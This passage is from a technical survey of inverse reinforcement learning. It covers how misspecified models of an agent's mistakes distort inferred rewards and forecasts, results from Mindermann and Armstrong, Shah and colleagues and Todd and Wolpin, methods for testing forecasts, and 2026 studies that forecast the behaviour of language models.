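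One analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the room. The agent reached X on 62% of its visits, so this analyst infers that X's reward is higher by 0.47. A second analyst also allows a preference for the left door. The best fit is a reward of 1 for the left door and no difference between the rooms, which reproduces the behaviour in both halls exactly. The record is more than 100 trillion times as probable under the second analyst's model as under the first's. But the second analyst has recovered none of the agent's preference for X, while the first has recovered about half of it.

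When someone labels the doors in the second hall, the agent goes to X on 73% of visits. The first analyst forecasts 62% and the second forecasts 27%. The second analyst has treated the effect of a false belief as a preference for the left door, which improves the fit but makes the forecast much worse. A third analyst who allowed for a false belief in the second hall instead would fit the record exactly as well as the second and forecast correctly, so the fit alone can't establish which explanation is correct.

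### When a misspecified model still forecasts well

A wrongly inferred preference can still give accurate forecasts as long as the agent keeps making the mistake that produced it. The table uses the earlier example of the agent in a single hall, who wrongly believes that the left door leads to X. The analyst knows that the left door leads to Y and has inferred that the agent values Y over X by 1. The agent notices each change shown in the table.

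| Change | Forecast for left | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Temperature doubles | 62% | 62% |
| Charge of 1 for using the left door | 50% | 50% |
| Someone swaps the rooms and tells the agent only that they have swapped | 27% | 27% |
| Room Y becomes worth 1 more | 88% | 50% |
| Someone labels the doors | 73% | 27% |

The first four forecasts are right because the false preference the analyst inferred and the agent's false belief cancel out. The swap is the most surprising case, since the dynamics have changed. The agent now believes that X is on the right, goes there on 73% of visits and finds Y again, as the analyst predicted. When Y becomes more valuable, the analyst expects the agent to go left more often, but it goes right more often because it thinks Y is there. The labels make the forecast fail because they correct the agent's belief but leave the analyst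 with a preference the agent never had.

A forecaster who suspects a patterned mistake should therefore ask whether the change will affect the mistake. If drivers have false beliefs about traffic on a road, an inferred reward that absorbs those beliefs may still predict their response to a toll on that road, but it is much less likely to predict their response to an app that shows them the actual traffic.

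## Learning the mistakes together with the reward

In the example with two halls, one analyst allowed for the agent preferring the left door, and another allowed for it having a false belief. Both explanations fitted the record exactly, but only the second analyst's forecasts were correct. Each analyst had decided in advance which kind of explanation to consider. Inferring the behaviour model from the record along with the reward would be safer, but the record alone can't determine both. Methods that try to learn an agent's mistakes therefore add assumptions or extra data.

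### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form. They call the behaviour model a planner, p, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill, false beliefs and habits. The agent consists of a planner and a reward, (p, R), but the analyst sees only the policy they produce together, π = p(R). To set aside sampling error, Mindermann and Armstrong assume the analyst knows the environment and the complete policy.

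They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always returns π does this for any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. If the analyst knows the planner, watching the agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. This may not help here, because an unknown planner could treat each environment differently.

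Three pairs fit any policy but explain nothing about it:

- a rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else
- an anti-rational planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else
- an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

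This is a serious problem for anyone acting on the agent's behalf. Whatever policy they choose, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. For example, if rooms X and Y each have a reward between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong room can lose up to 2, and tossing a coin can still lose up to 1 on average.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

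People often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes any pair fitting the policy can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. For every pair (p, R) that fits,

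K(uninformative pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra code. The true pair can therefore be simpler than the uninformative ones by at most c. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that encodes the true pair in a single letter. The result applies to languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

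Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without a proof, that any pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the uninformative ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing a reasonable pair therefore takes information that the policy doesn't contain.

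Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* extends the result to measures that also count a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures of them. For example, the planner could be indifferent in half of the states and rational in the other half, where the reward is for whatever the agent did.

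Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The analyst can't get these from observation. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Forecasting an agent and knowing what it wants

The theorem still allows forecasts in the recorded environment, where every pair that fits gives the same policy. In a changed environment, only some pairs still agree. Suppose an agent in the hall always goes left, into room X. Someone then swaps the rooms, and the agent knows it. The last column of the table shows what a rational planner given each row's reward would do after the swap.

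| Planner | Reward | Forecast after the swap | Rational planner with the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Likes room X | Right | Right |
| Anti-rational | Dislikes room X | Right | Left |
| Rational | Likes going left | Left | Left |
| Anti-rational | Dislikes going left | Left | Right |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Left | Either |

An agent that likes room X and chooses well behaves exactly like one that dislikes room X and always chooses the worst option. This holds in every environment, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. A forecaster who keeps the planner and the reward together can therefore ignore this ambiguity. It causes harm when someone pairs the inferred reward with a rational planner instead, for example in a program meant to help the agent. If the reward had the wrong sign, the program would work towards what the agent least wants.

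Adding a known payment to an inferred reward can also produce a wrong forecast. For a softmax agent, reversing the signs of both the reward and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The commuter who takes route A on 70% of days could value A at 0.85 more than B with a temperature of 1, or at 0.85 less with a temperature of −1. Subtracting a toll of 1 from A's reward lowers the forecast to 46% with the positive temperature but raises it to 86% with the negative one. The two models give the same forecast only if the toll's sign is also reversed in the model with the negative temperature. An analyst who assumes that commuters dislike paying can rule out the negative temperature if a price rise reduces the use of a route, but that assumption is itself normative.

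A forecaster who keeps the planner and reward together still can't tell whether the agent likes room X or likes going left, and those explanations lead to different forecasts. Sometimes a wrong explanation still leads to the right forecast. Suppose the agent goes left purely from habit. A forecaster who mistakes the habit for a preference will correctly predict that the agent keeps going left after the swap, even if the agent would much rather be in the room on the right. The mistake could make the forecast wrong if someone charged for the left door, because a high enough charge would outweigh a preference but may not change a habit.

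Agents can also want opposite things but act the same way because their beliefs differ. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has those two cards. If she could see that Bob's hand was weak, she would call in the first case and fold in the second. Examining how Alice reaches her decision could show which explanation is right, but only if the analyst knows what each part of that process represents.

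Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in the blog post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose an analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out roughly what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this far from solved. A forecaster with the table could predict the person's behavior without solving this problem, because the table already lists what the person would do.

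Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce fairly good predictions of human behaviour, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person. To do better, a program has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't identify the mistakes, because a model that reproduces them is more accurate than one that leaves them out. Forecasting is easier because a forecast should include the mistakes but doesn't need to label them.

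### Learning the planner from many tasks

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner. The paper assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which lets the analyst combine evidence from many tasks. This assumption doesn't solve the problem of reversed signs, so the paper tried two ways of adding information.

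In one method, the analyst knows the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks and trains a neural network to turn those rewards into the observed policies. The analyst then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. In the other method, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and the analyst then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

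Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged how often their moves would fail. Adding a version of each kind with softmax noise brought the total to 12. Each method had 8,000 recorded policies, and the method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to train the network. The score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it planned with the inferred reward.

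On average, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method that started from optimal behaviour scored 86.4%. Assuming a softmax demonstrator gave 79.7%, and assuming an optimal one gave 67.0%. Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact algorithm also scored above 96% for most of the noiseless biased demonstrators, but about 9% for an otherwise optimal demonstrator with softmax noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

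They also tested forecasts by moving the walls of the grids while keeping the rewards the same. The table gives the results for optimal demonstrators.

| Method | Reward earned by an optimal planner | Actions predicted after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that started from optimal behaviour | 88.5% | 63.6% |
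| Network with neither | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with neither kind of extra information made the best forecasts, but its inferred reward was almost useless to any other planner. The exact algorithm recovered the most useful reward, but its predictions were little better than the 20% accuracy expected from choosing at random among the five available actions. High accuracy was difficult because several actions were often equally good. The results still show that a more useful inferred reward does not always bring better forecasts, even after the environment changes.

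### Learning from labelled rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples for which the true reward is known. These known rewards replace a normative assumption.

The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose the training examples all come from agents that wrongly believe the left door leads to room X. The agents that go left prefer X, so the network learns to infer a preference for X when an agent goes left, and it can do this without representing the false belief. If a new agent has seen labels on the doors and goes left because it wants Y, the network will still infer a preference for X.

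Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. In practice, the method can need a lot of data. For a simulated robot arm, they normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 reward-labelled states, for a total of 12.8 million labels.

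They then trained a new policy on each inferred reward and scored how close it came to the goal, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and place it at the goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal. The new policies scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward and zero or less for methods that imitate the demonstrator.

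In a harder test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. For a simple reaching task, the method scored 0.93 with the full data and 0.50 with only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task. For picking and placing, the corresponding scores were 0.78 and 0.02. When the labelled states did not cover every state the new policy might reach, the policy sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward. On the grids from Shah and colleagues, the method matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards for every kind of demonstrator.

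These scores measure how well the method infers what an agent wants, not how well it forecasts what the agent will do. In the harder test, a planner with the inferred reward moves towards the goal while the demonstrator circles a point on the other side. To forecast the demonstrator's behaviour after a change, an analyst would have to combine the inferred reward with a model that predicts behaviour from rewards, like the network that Shah and colleagues trained on known rewards.

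### Learning only part of the planner

With less data, an analyst can fix some parts of the planner and learn the rest. For the driver who used the highway on 49% of mornings because they overestimated the chance of a jam, the highway's Q-value is −10 − 0.9qx, where q is the driver's estimate of that chance and x is the penalty for leaving a jam. The analyst can infer from the driver's record that qx is 4.5, but can't infer q or x separately. If the analyst also knows that the penalty is 15, they can infer that the driver believes the chance is 0.3.

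*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for this approach. The analyst decides which factors to impose and which to learn, such as how flexible an agent's decisions are or how optimistic its beliefs are. *More Than Irrational* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents with imperfect memory. It assumes a model of how the agent forgets, then infers the model's details from behaviour. It also assumes that both the agent and the analyst know the true dynamics. According to the paper, the memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

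If analysts can't determine the agent's beliefs, a range of forecasts may be the best they can offer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take after a change, given all the models of the world consistent with its past behaviour.

### Learning one person's habits

If the analyst already knows the reward, a few minutes of behaviour can be enough to learn a person's habits. An ordinary softmax model can't learn them, because it treats the person's errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With a known reward, the softmax model gives the same forecast for the fifth day as for the first, with B more likely than A.

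Now suppose people often walk around an obstacle. The left and right sides are equally good, and half of all passes are on each side, but each walker tends to keep to one side. A softmax model gives a 50% probability that a particular walker will go left, however many times that walker has gone left in the data.

A better model gives each walker their own probability of going left, drawn from a Beta(0.25, 0.25) distribution. This distribution has an average of 50% but puts most walkers near 0% or 100%. About 62% of them use the same side at least nine times in ten. After L passes on the left and R on the right, the forecast for left is

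(L + 0.25)/(L + R + 0.5)

It begins at 50% and rises to 83% after one left, 90% after two and 93% after three. If the walker then goes right once, it falls to 72%.

The Boltzmann policy distribution applies this idea to whole policies. It starts from a base distribution that favours consistent behaviour, then multiplies each policy's weight by exp(J(π)/T), where J(π) is the policy's expected total discounted reward. Good policies are therefore more probable, but an agent that has chosen a poor one is likely to keep following it. When the sides of the obstacle are equally good, this weighting has no effect. If always going left lowers J(π)/T by 2, the forecast for left starts at 22% and rises to 89% after three lefts.

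Exact calculation is impractical in larger environments, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that produces a different policy for each random input, and reward it for earning a high return while keeping the policies varied. They then generate games from 50,000 of these policies and train another network to predict the next action from the game so far. The method needs the reward and a model of the environment, but no human data.

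They tested the Boltzmann policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The task was to predict a player's next action from the earlier part of a roughly three-minute game. In all three kitchen layouts, a softmax model and an optimal policy predicted no better than chance. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning trained on recordings of other games.

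Part of the difference arises because most recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well just by predicting that players would do nothing. A version that ignored the reward therefore seemed at first to rival the full method, but it predicted the other actions poorly. When "stay" actions were excluded, behaviour cloning was slightly more accurate than the Boltzmann policy distribution. The softmax model improved but was still less accurate than both.

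The method learns a person's habits in one environment. If the kitchen layout changes, the analyst has to compute a new distribution of policies and learn the player's habits again. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This assumption could help the analyst apply a mistake learned in one layout to a new one, but only if the new layout is similar enough.

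Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they did not test this. The model would at least make an analyst more cautious. If a walker has no preference between the sides, a softmax model gives ten lefts in a row a probability of about 0.1%, so ten lefts look like strong evidence that the walker prefers the left. Under the Beta(0.25, 0.25) distribution, the probability is 28%. An analyst who wants to know whether people prefer one side should therefore watch many walkers, since more passes by the same person mostly confirm that person's habit.

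## Testing a forecast against behaviour

Predicting a player's next move in a familiar kitchen tests how well a model captures that player's habits, but not how well it would predict their moves in a new kitchen. Many of the wrong forecasts in the earlier examples came from rewards that reproduced the recorded behaviour exactly. To find such errors, a forecaster has to compare forecasts with what agents did after conditions changed.

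### Holding out whole environments

Testing a model on the later part of the same record, as Barnes and colleagues did with Google Maps trips, can't distinguish between the rewards in the feasible set. In the two-door example, the true reward and the log-policy reward both forecast that the agent will go left on 73% of later visits. If the analyst instead holds out the visits after the room swap, the true reward forecasts 27% and the log-policy reward 73%, and ten visits will typically favour the true reward by about 100 to 1.

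The held-out change should be of the same kind as the one to be forecast. Rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same response to a toll, so a reward that passes a test with a toll may still mispredict behaviour when roadworks change the dynamics. It also helps to hold out several environments, because a reward can pass a single test by luck. If it is no better than a coin toss at predicting whether an action will become more or less common, it has a 50% chance of being right about one change but only a 3% chance of being right about all five in a set of five. If the forecast is for people the analyst has never observed, the test should also hold out all the data from some people, because a model can score well on people it has already seen only by learning their habits.

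*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 places, some of which they may wrongly believe are closed. The study reserves two of the simulator's ten patterns of belief for testing. The method learns from the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplies, so it isn't IRL.

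The change also has to be large enough for its effect to be detectable. For the commuter who uses route A on 70% of days, softmax at a temperature of 1 forecasts that a toll of 0.1 will reduce this to 68%. The analyst would need about 1,800 days of data for a 95% confidence interval to typically exclude 70%. With a toll of 1, about 17 days would be enough.

### Scoring the probabilities

Counting how often the agent took the forecast's most probable action hides large errors. A logarithmic score also accounts for the probabilities. To compute it, the analyst averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to each action the agent took. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores of five forecasts for the agent after the room swap, when it goes left on 27% of visits.

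| Forecast for left | Top choice correct | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 73% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 73% | 0.85 |
| 0% | 73% | Infinite |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 73% | 27% | 1.04 |

The first three forecasts have the same top choice, but the 5% forecast scores worse than a coin toss. The 0% forecast, which assumes an optimal agent, fails completely the first time the agent goes left. No forecast based on the same information can average below 0.58, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the agent's randomness. An analyst who can put the agent in the same situation many times can estimate this limit and tell a poor forecast from an unpredictable agent.

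The score means little without a baseline, and two are useful. The first assumes that the agent will do each thing as often as before. Doering and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, which ranks places by how often a pedestrian has gone to them. The second is behaviour cloning, which can do better than the first if the copied policy takes features of the environment into account. The forecaster should train the cloned policy carefully. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, got cloned models of Overcooked players to work in unseen kitchens by starting the training from a near-optimal policy. If an inferred reward can't beat both baselines after a change, the forecaster has no reason to use it.

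### Refitting and measuring the range

The analyst should also refit the reward under a second behaviour model and repeat the forecast. If the first model was Bayesian softmax, the second could be maximum causal entropy, or a model of whatever mistake the analyst suspects. Changing only the temperature is a weaker check because it leaves many forecasts unchanged unless something, such as a toll, fixes the reward scale.

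The next step is to measure how much the forecast varies across rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well. Refitting from several random starting points can understate this variation, because a penalty on large rewards may lead every run to the same answer. A better method is to search directly for the rewards that give the highest and lowest forecasts while still fitting the observed behaviour. With limited data, the analyst can keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the best, which gives an approximate 95% interval for a single forecast.

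For the driver at the junction, using potential shaping to shift the value of a jam by one unit moves the highway's forecast Q-value during the roadworks by 0.27. Suppose the fitted reward is the true one and the forecast is 6%. If the analyst knows the value of a jam to within 2 units, possible forecasts range from 4% to 10%, but if the analyst knows it only to within 15 units, they range from 0.1% to 79%. With that much uncertainty, the 6% forecast depends almost entirely on how the method chose among the rewards.

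The range also helps to diagnose a failed forecast. If the observed behaviour lies inside the range, a different reward could have predicted it, so the analyst may have chosen the wrong one. If it lies clearly outside, no allowed reward would have worked, and the mistake must be in the behaviour model, the dynamics or the restrictions on the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Good held-out fit in the old environment, failure in the new one, and the new behaviour is inside the range | The reward is non-identifiable and the method chose the wrong one |
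| The new behaviour is outside the range | A wrong behaviour model, wrong dynamics or a false restriction on the reward |
| The forecast stays the same however much the dynamics change | The method has learned something close to the log-policy reward |
| The top choice is usually right but the logarithmic score is poor | A wrong temperature, or an optimal model of a random agent |
| Errors repeat within one agent but differ between agents | Habits, or differences in preference that a shared reward ignores |
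| Most agents make the same unexpected choice in the same states | A shared false belief, or information missing from the record |
| Errors shrink in the weeks after the change | The agents were slow to notice the change or are still learning |
| The odds between two options shift when a third appears | Near-duplicate options, or another failure of softmax |

These are only the most likely causes. For example, a habit and a stable preference can produce the same repeated error, and the analyst may need to make a second change to tell them apart.

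### Field experiments

A randomised field experiment is a particularly good test. The analyst fits a model to people whose circumstances have not changed, uses it to forecast the behaviour of a randomly chosen group whose circumstances have changed, and compares the forecast with what that group did. In an early example described in a review by Todd and Wolpin (2023), the economist David Wise fitted a model of housing demand to a control group and used it in 1985 to forecast the effect of a rent subsidy.

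Todd and Wolpin's own test concerned Progresa, a Mexican programme that from the late 1990s paid poor rural families whose children attended school. They described the test in a 2003 working paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, which they published in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The programme randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to serve as controls. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income, and more than three quarters of the money depended on school attendance.

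In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will go to school, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the parents' preferences using dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL. They used data on families in the control villages and on families in the other villages before payments began.

With the subsidy added, the model's attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 came within 0.5 percentage points of the observed rate for girls and 0.8 points for boys, both roughly 75%. This agreement is partly luck, because the groups had only about 220 girls and 260 boys, which gives the observed rates margins of error of at least 5 points. Without the subsidy, the model's rates for this age group tended to be a few points too low. A model that predicts too low a rate before a change and the correct rate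 afterwards overstates the effect of the change, so a forecaster should score the predicted change as well as the predicted level.

The model predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' attendance in the treatment villages by 10.1 points, which is within the range of the experimental estimates (7.9 to 10.3). A forecast of no change would have been about 8 to 10 points too low. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero, so they give little reason to prefer the model to a forecast of no change. The model also overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, although the experiment measured the subsidy's effect on this group imprecisely.

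Errors also grew when the model had to forecast further ahead. When it started from each family's situation in the survey year, its predicted attendance rates without the subsidy were off by up to 5 percentage points for children aged 12 to 15. When it had to simulate each family's decisions from the time of marriage, the predicted rates were 6 to 10 points too low.

### Why the school forecast worked

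No family in the data had received the subsidy, and the direct price of attending school didn't vary between families. But a child at school gives up a wage, and wages varied, partly with the distance to the nearest city. Suppose that 60% of children attend school in villages where they could earn 500 pesos a month, and 75% attend in villages where they could earn 300. If parents compare only the money gained or lost, a subsidy of 200 pesos a month in the first group of villages has the same effect as cutting the wage to 300, so attendance there should rise to 75%.

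This reasoning holds only if parents value a peso of subsidy as much as a peso their child earns, and if parents in the two groups of villages value schooling equally. Todd and Wolpin allowed families to differ in their preferences, but assumed that distance to a city did not directly affect how much parents valued their children's time at home. They could not test whether parents treat the two kinds of income differently, because that would require data from after the payments began. They cite a rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago that used such data and allowed for a difference.

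The effect of the subsidy was also easy to forecast because it added a known amount to the reward of one action and left the rest of the parents' problem largely unchanged. Potential shaping does not affect forecasts about such changes, and wages determined the scale of the rewards in pesos. The effect of a change in how likely children are to pass each grade would have been harder to forecast, because such a change alters the dynamics. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to forecast the effects of a graduation bonus and of payments without an attendance requirement, but the experiment didn't test those forecasts.

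In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) extended adversarial IRL to readers of serialised fiction, who can pay for the next episode, wait for free access or stop reading. They fitted the model to 15 months of reading and payment data, with assumptions that make the reward of each action identifiable and allow for different kinds of reader. Rawat and Rust cite both this study and Todd and Wolpin's as cases in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment. They attribute such successes to the models' identifying assumptions being at least approximately correct, and warn that a structural model with the wrong assumptions can fail in the same way as behaviour cloning.

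Models that infer preferences do not always forecast behaviour better than purely statistical models. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise of a company that offered older workers a bonus to retire. A model of the workers' preferences, fitted to data from before the offer, predicted the bonus's effect better than a statistical model. But when Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later occupations, their model of preferences predicted white-collar jobs better than a statistical model and blue-collar jobs worse.

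### Simulated drivers

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches while deliberately making the behaviour model wrong. In the simulation, a robot car must change lanes because two trucks block its way. It does best by merging in front of a simulated human driver, who will slow down to make room. One version assumed that the driver plans optimally and used IRL to infer how much the driver cares about things such as avoiding collisions and making progress. Another used a neural network trained to predict the driver's actions directly.

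When the assumptions about the driver were correct, the IRL robot merged in front even though it had seen the driver only alone on the road, because its model already included the driver's preference for avoiding collisions. The neural network did not learn that the driver would make room, even when the robot used the network to drive and collect more data. The network predicted that the driver would not yield, so the robot never tried to merge in front and never saw the driver yield. When Swamy and colleagues added examples of successful merges, the network performed as well as IRL, but it needed about ten times as much data.

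Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver to violate the assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots or planned only one step ahead, and one aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The IRL robot still earned at least as much reward as the one with the neural network. It also tended to do better when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones.

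The aggressive driver shows why this is not evidence of better forecasts. IRL wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. Merging turned out to be the better choice in the long run, but the robot had not planned far enough ahead to see that, so the forecasting error cancelled out a planning error. In an earlier version of the task, where the robot approached from behind to make the driver move aside, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. A forecaster should therefore score the predictions themselves, not only the results of acting on them. Swamy and colleagues expect that direct prediction would usually overtake IRL with enough data of the right kind.

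### Language models as agents

Three studies from 2026 forecast the behaviour of language models, but only one infers a reward. Of the three, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the most favourable to treating a model as a coherent agent. It tests whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief that something is true, can predict the model's answers to many prompts. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. There were 500 cases of each kind, and for each case Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses, including probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

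In the version that they tested on new kinds of prompt, the log-odds that the model acts are

α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here z is the inferred belief, logit(z) is its log-odds, and τ is the belief above which acting is worthwhile. A bet that wins 4 or loses 1 is worth taking if the belief is above 20%. If α is 0 and β is 3, a model with a belief of 30% takes this bet 83% of the time. It takes a bet that wins 2 or loses 1 about 39% of the time, because that bet is worthwhile only above 33%. This formula resembles a softmax policy, with β controlling how consistently the model acts on its belief, but it isn't IRL because the prompts state the payoffs and the analyst infers the belief.

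Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from some responses and used it to forecast the others. For the most capable models, the forecasts had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of comparisons between cases that the forecast ranks correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. Concordance doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size, so they also report that the forecasts explained 60% to 90% of the variance. They then held out an entire way of presenting the decision, an entire domain, or both. Forecasts stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, although the payoffs were equivalent.

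These results support assuming a coherent agent when a capable model makes a single decision with stated payoffs. They don't show that the model would pursue a stable goal over many steps. The model's belief can also change between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probability estimates came from differences in the reasoning text they had produced.

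Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a form of IRL that looks one step ahead. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. Okcu and colleagues gave each state a value based on the model's internal activations, and assumed that the agent chooses among neighbouring states by softmax. They fitted the values to the agent's moves and tested them on held-out states in the same grid. The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves when it reasoned first, and 29.2% when it was forced to answer immediately. Random guessing among the four moves would predict 25%.

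The method can work when the actions are consistent. In a separate four-room environment, it predicted 96.0% of moves when Okcu and colleagues trained and tested it on optimal moves, but 45.4% when they used the agent's own moves. A coherent softmax agent with a high temperature is also hard to predict, so the low figure doesn't prove that the agent is incoherent. Comparing logarithmic scores with the agent's own randomness would help distinguish incoherence from a high temperature. A forecast that the agent takes a shortest path would be another useful baseline. At intermediate points in its reasoning, the agent already favoured an optimal move 76.7% of the time, which suggests that this forecast might beat the fitted values.

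The agent's reasoning text was much more informative. The agent gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the text and 92% in the last quarter. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the agent usually favoured the move that matched the reasoning. A forecaster who sees only the grid therefore lacks information that strongly affects the choice.

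In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) train a copy of a language model to read one of the original model's answers, with its reasoning, and predict how the original would behave in other runs. This uses the reasoning text without inferring a belief or a reward. One task is to predict how often the original would repeat the answer, and the other is to predict how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get training data, they run the original model ten times on each prompt and each altered prompt.

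For the model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasts of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same text but not this training, reached 0.22 and 0.27. Like behaviour cloning, the method doesn't require the model to be coherent, but it depends on data similar to what the forecaster was trained on. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on a third. The correlations for repeated answers were only 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12, depending on which dataset they held out. After some further training on the held-out dataset, the correlations rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19.
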